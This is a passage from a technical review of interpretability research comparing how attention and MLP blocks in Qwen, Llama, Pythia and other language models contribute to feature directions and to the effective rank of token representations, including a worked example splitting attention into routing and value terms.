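The largest opposition in this table is between the effect of attention alone and the combined effect of attention and MLPs. This fits the earlier evidence that later blocks partly undo what earlier blocks write. The table shows which paths oppose each other but doesn't give each path's share of the effect.

Random directions of the same length also produced cancellation. In the first set of names, $R$ was 0.07 lower for the colour direction than for random directions in Llama, and only 0.02 lower in Qwen, where the difference could be due to chance. Much of the cancellation therefore seems to come from how the later layers respond to almost any change.

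The result also depends on how neurons are grouped. On another 256 pairs of names, Shu split the last MLP into a selected eighth of its neurons and the rest. The total effect stayed the same, but the gap between the colour direction and random directions grew from 0.03 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.05 to 0.17 in Llama, because neurons with opposing effects had been cancelling out within the single "MLP" category.

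These path effects are derivatives, so Shu also tested the opposition in real runs of both models. Weakening the response of two selected heads by 10% increased the colour direction's effect on the output, as expected if those heads oppose it. The increase was only 0.00004 logits in Qwen and 0.00015 in Llama. When Shu changed words in the prompt instead of adding a vector, the increases were about 0.018 and 0.070.

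A companion paper, *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), examined whether such a direction helps the model pick the colour of the person in the question. On average, the direction helped in Qwen and hurt in Llama. In Llama, the attention-only paths had a negative effect, which the mixed paths partly offset.

The sign of a path's contribution can change with the prompt even within one model, so the contribution can't be a fixed property of the feature or the model. When Shu presented the task differently but kept the added vector and the possible answers the same, the average effect in Qwen changed from +0.0065 to −0.0018 logits. Qwen still chose the right colour of the two 82% of the time, so it hadn't stopped doing the task. Llama's effect stayed positive under the same change.

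### Dividing attention's share again

Shu also splits attention's part into the routing and value terms from the layer equations. Routing is the source's effect on the attention weights, and value is its effect on the content that the head moves. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) further divides routing into changes to the query and changes to the keys. The query part matters only if the change is at the attending token.

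The balance between routing and value depends on where the head already attends. In the earlier example of a head with two positions, the source has activation 2, the OV circuit connects it to the target with a weight of 0.8, and the other position contributes nothing. Suppose each unit of the source's activation also adds 1 to its own position's attention score.

If the attention weight is 0.5, a small rise in the source changes the target by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ per unit through the value term. The routing term gives $0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.4$, so each supplies half of the total effect. At an attention weight of 0.98, the value term gives 0.78 and routing only 0.03. Routing's share falls below 4%, although the source and the head's weights haven't changed. Shares based on derivatives will therefore understate routing in any head that already attends almost entirely to one token, even if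 the source caused it to attend there.

### Opposite effects on rank

Attention and the MLP can also have opposite effects on the whole set of vectors in a prompt. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured how many independent patterns of variation the tokens' vectors contain at each layer. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance that belongs to pattern $i$, the effective rank is

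$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2. If one accounts for 90% of the variance and the other 10%, the effective rank falls to 1.38.

In 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families, the effective rank of multiple-choice prompts typically fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose. Eliasof measured the effects of attention and the MLP at this minimum in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three question-answering datasets. Attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Attention raised it and the MLP lowered it in all six combinations of model and dataset.

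Attention heads can add variation between tokens by bringing them different information, even though attention mixes tokens together. An MLP can concentrate variation by strengthening one feature that some tokens have and others lack, although it handles each token separately. This would explain how an MLP can create new features and still lower the rank.

The rank stops falling and starts rising around its minimum, so a layer there should have little net effect, and it is not very surprising that the two effects nearly balance. The fairly large changes that the two blocks make in opposite directions are more informative. The measurement covers only that point in the network, and a 5% change in rank doesn't show which block has more influence on the answer.

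Another of Eliasof's experiments measured the effect on the model's answer. He swapped one answer option for another with the same number of tokens. Then, near the rank minimum, he copied only the new option's residual vectors into a run on the original prompt. The new option became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases. The residual stream held the information at the option's tokens, but later tokens could use it only through attention. Neither route could have changed the answer alone, so there is no natural way to divide the influence between them.

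### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. The near-perfect linear fit and the growing number of persistent features in late layers of Gemma 2 2B both describe how much survives from one layer to the next. These results are compatible with the strong MLP effects in Pythia-160M, because an MLP can change a few target features a lot while leaving most of the vector unchanged.

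Laptev and colleagues found few features with an active match in the attention output, but on prompts like "Aunt Sally" the model can't give the right answer without heads that copy the name. Attention may introduce a recognisable feature at only a few tokens, and those may be the tokens that determine the answer. Its output may also be hard to match if an MLP has to amplify or combine it first. Laptev and colleagues counted matches for all active features on ordinary text, while the circuit studies mostly used prompts that require information from earlier tokens.

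Differences in depth explain some of the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP-born features became less common after layer 18, about 72% of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof found the rank minimum only about 11% of the way through, while answers read from intermediate layers were most accurate about 74% of the way through. Results on attention and MLPs at the rank minimum therefore describe a much earlier stage than the one where the model settles on an answer. The similar depths of 72% and 74% may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different models, texts and measures.

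The opposite signs in Qwen and Llama are harder to explain. Both models did the same colour task and Shu intervened halfway through each, so depth and task are unlikely to be the main reason. The models differ in training data, size and number of layers, and Qwen's result also changed sign depending on how the prompt was presented.

How each route's influence changes with model size is also an open question. The 2025 and 2026 measurements in this section cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the four-path results for language models go up to only 1.5 billion. None of them measures all four routes on the same features, so there is no single ranking for these smaller models to compare with results from larger ones.
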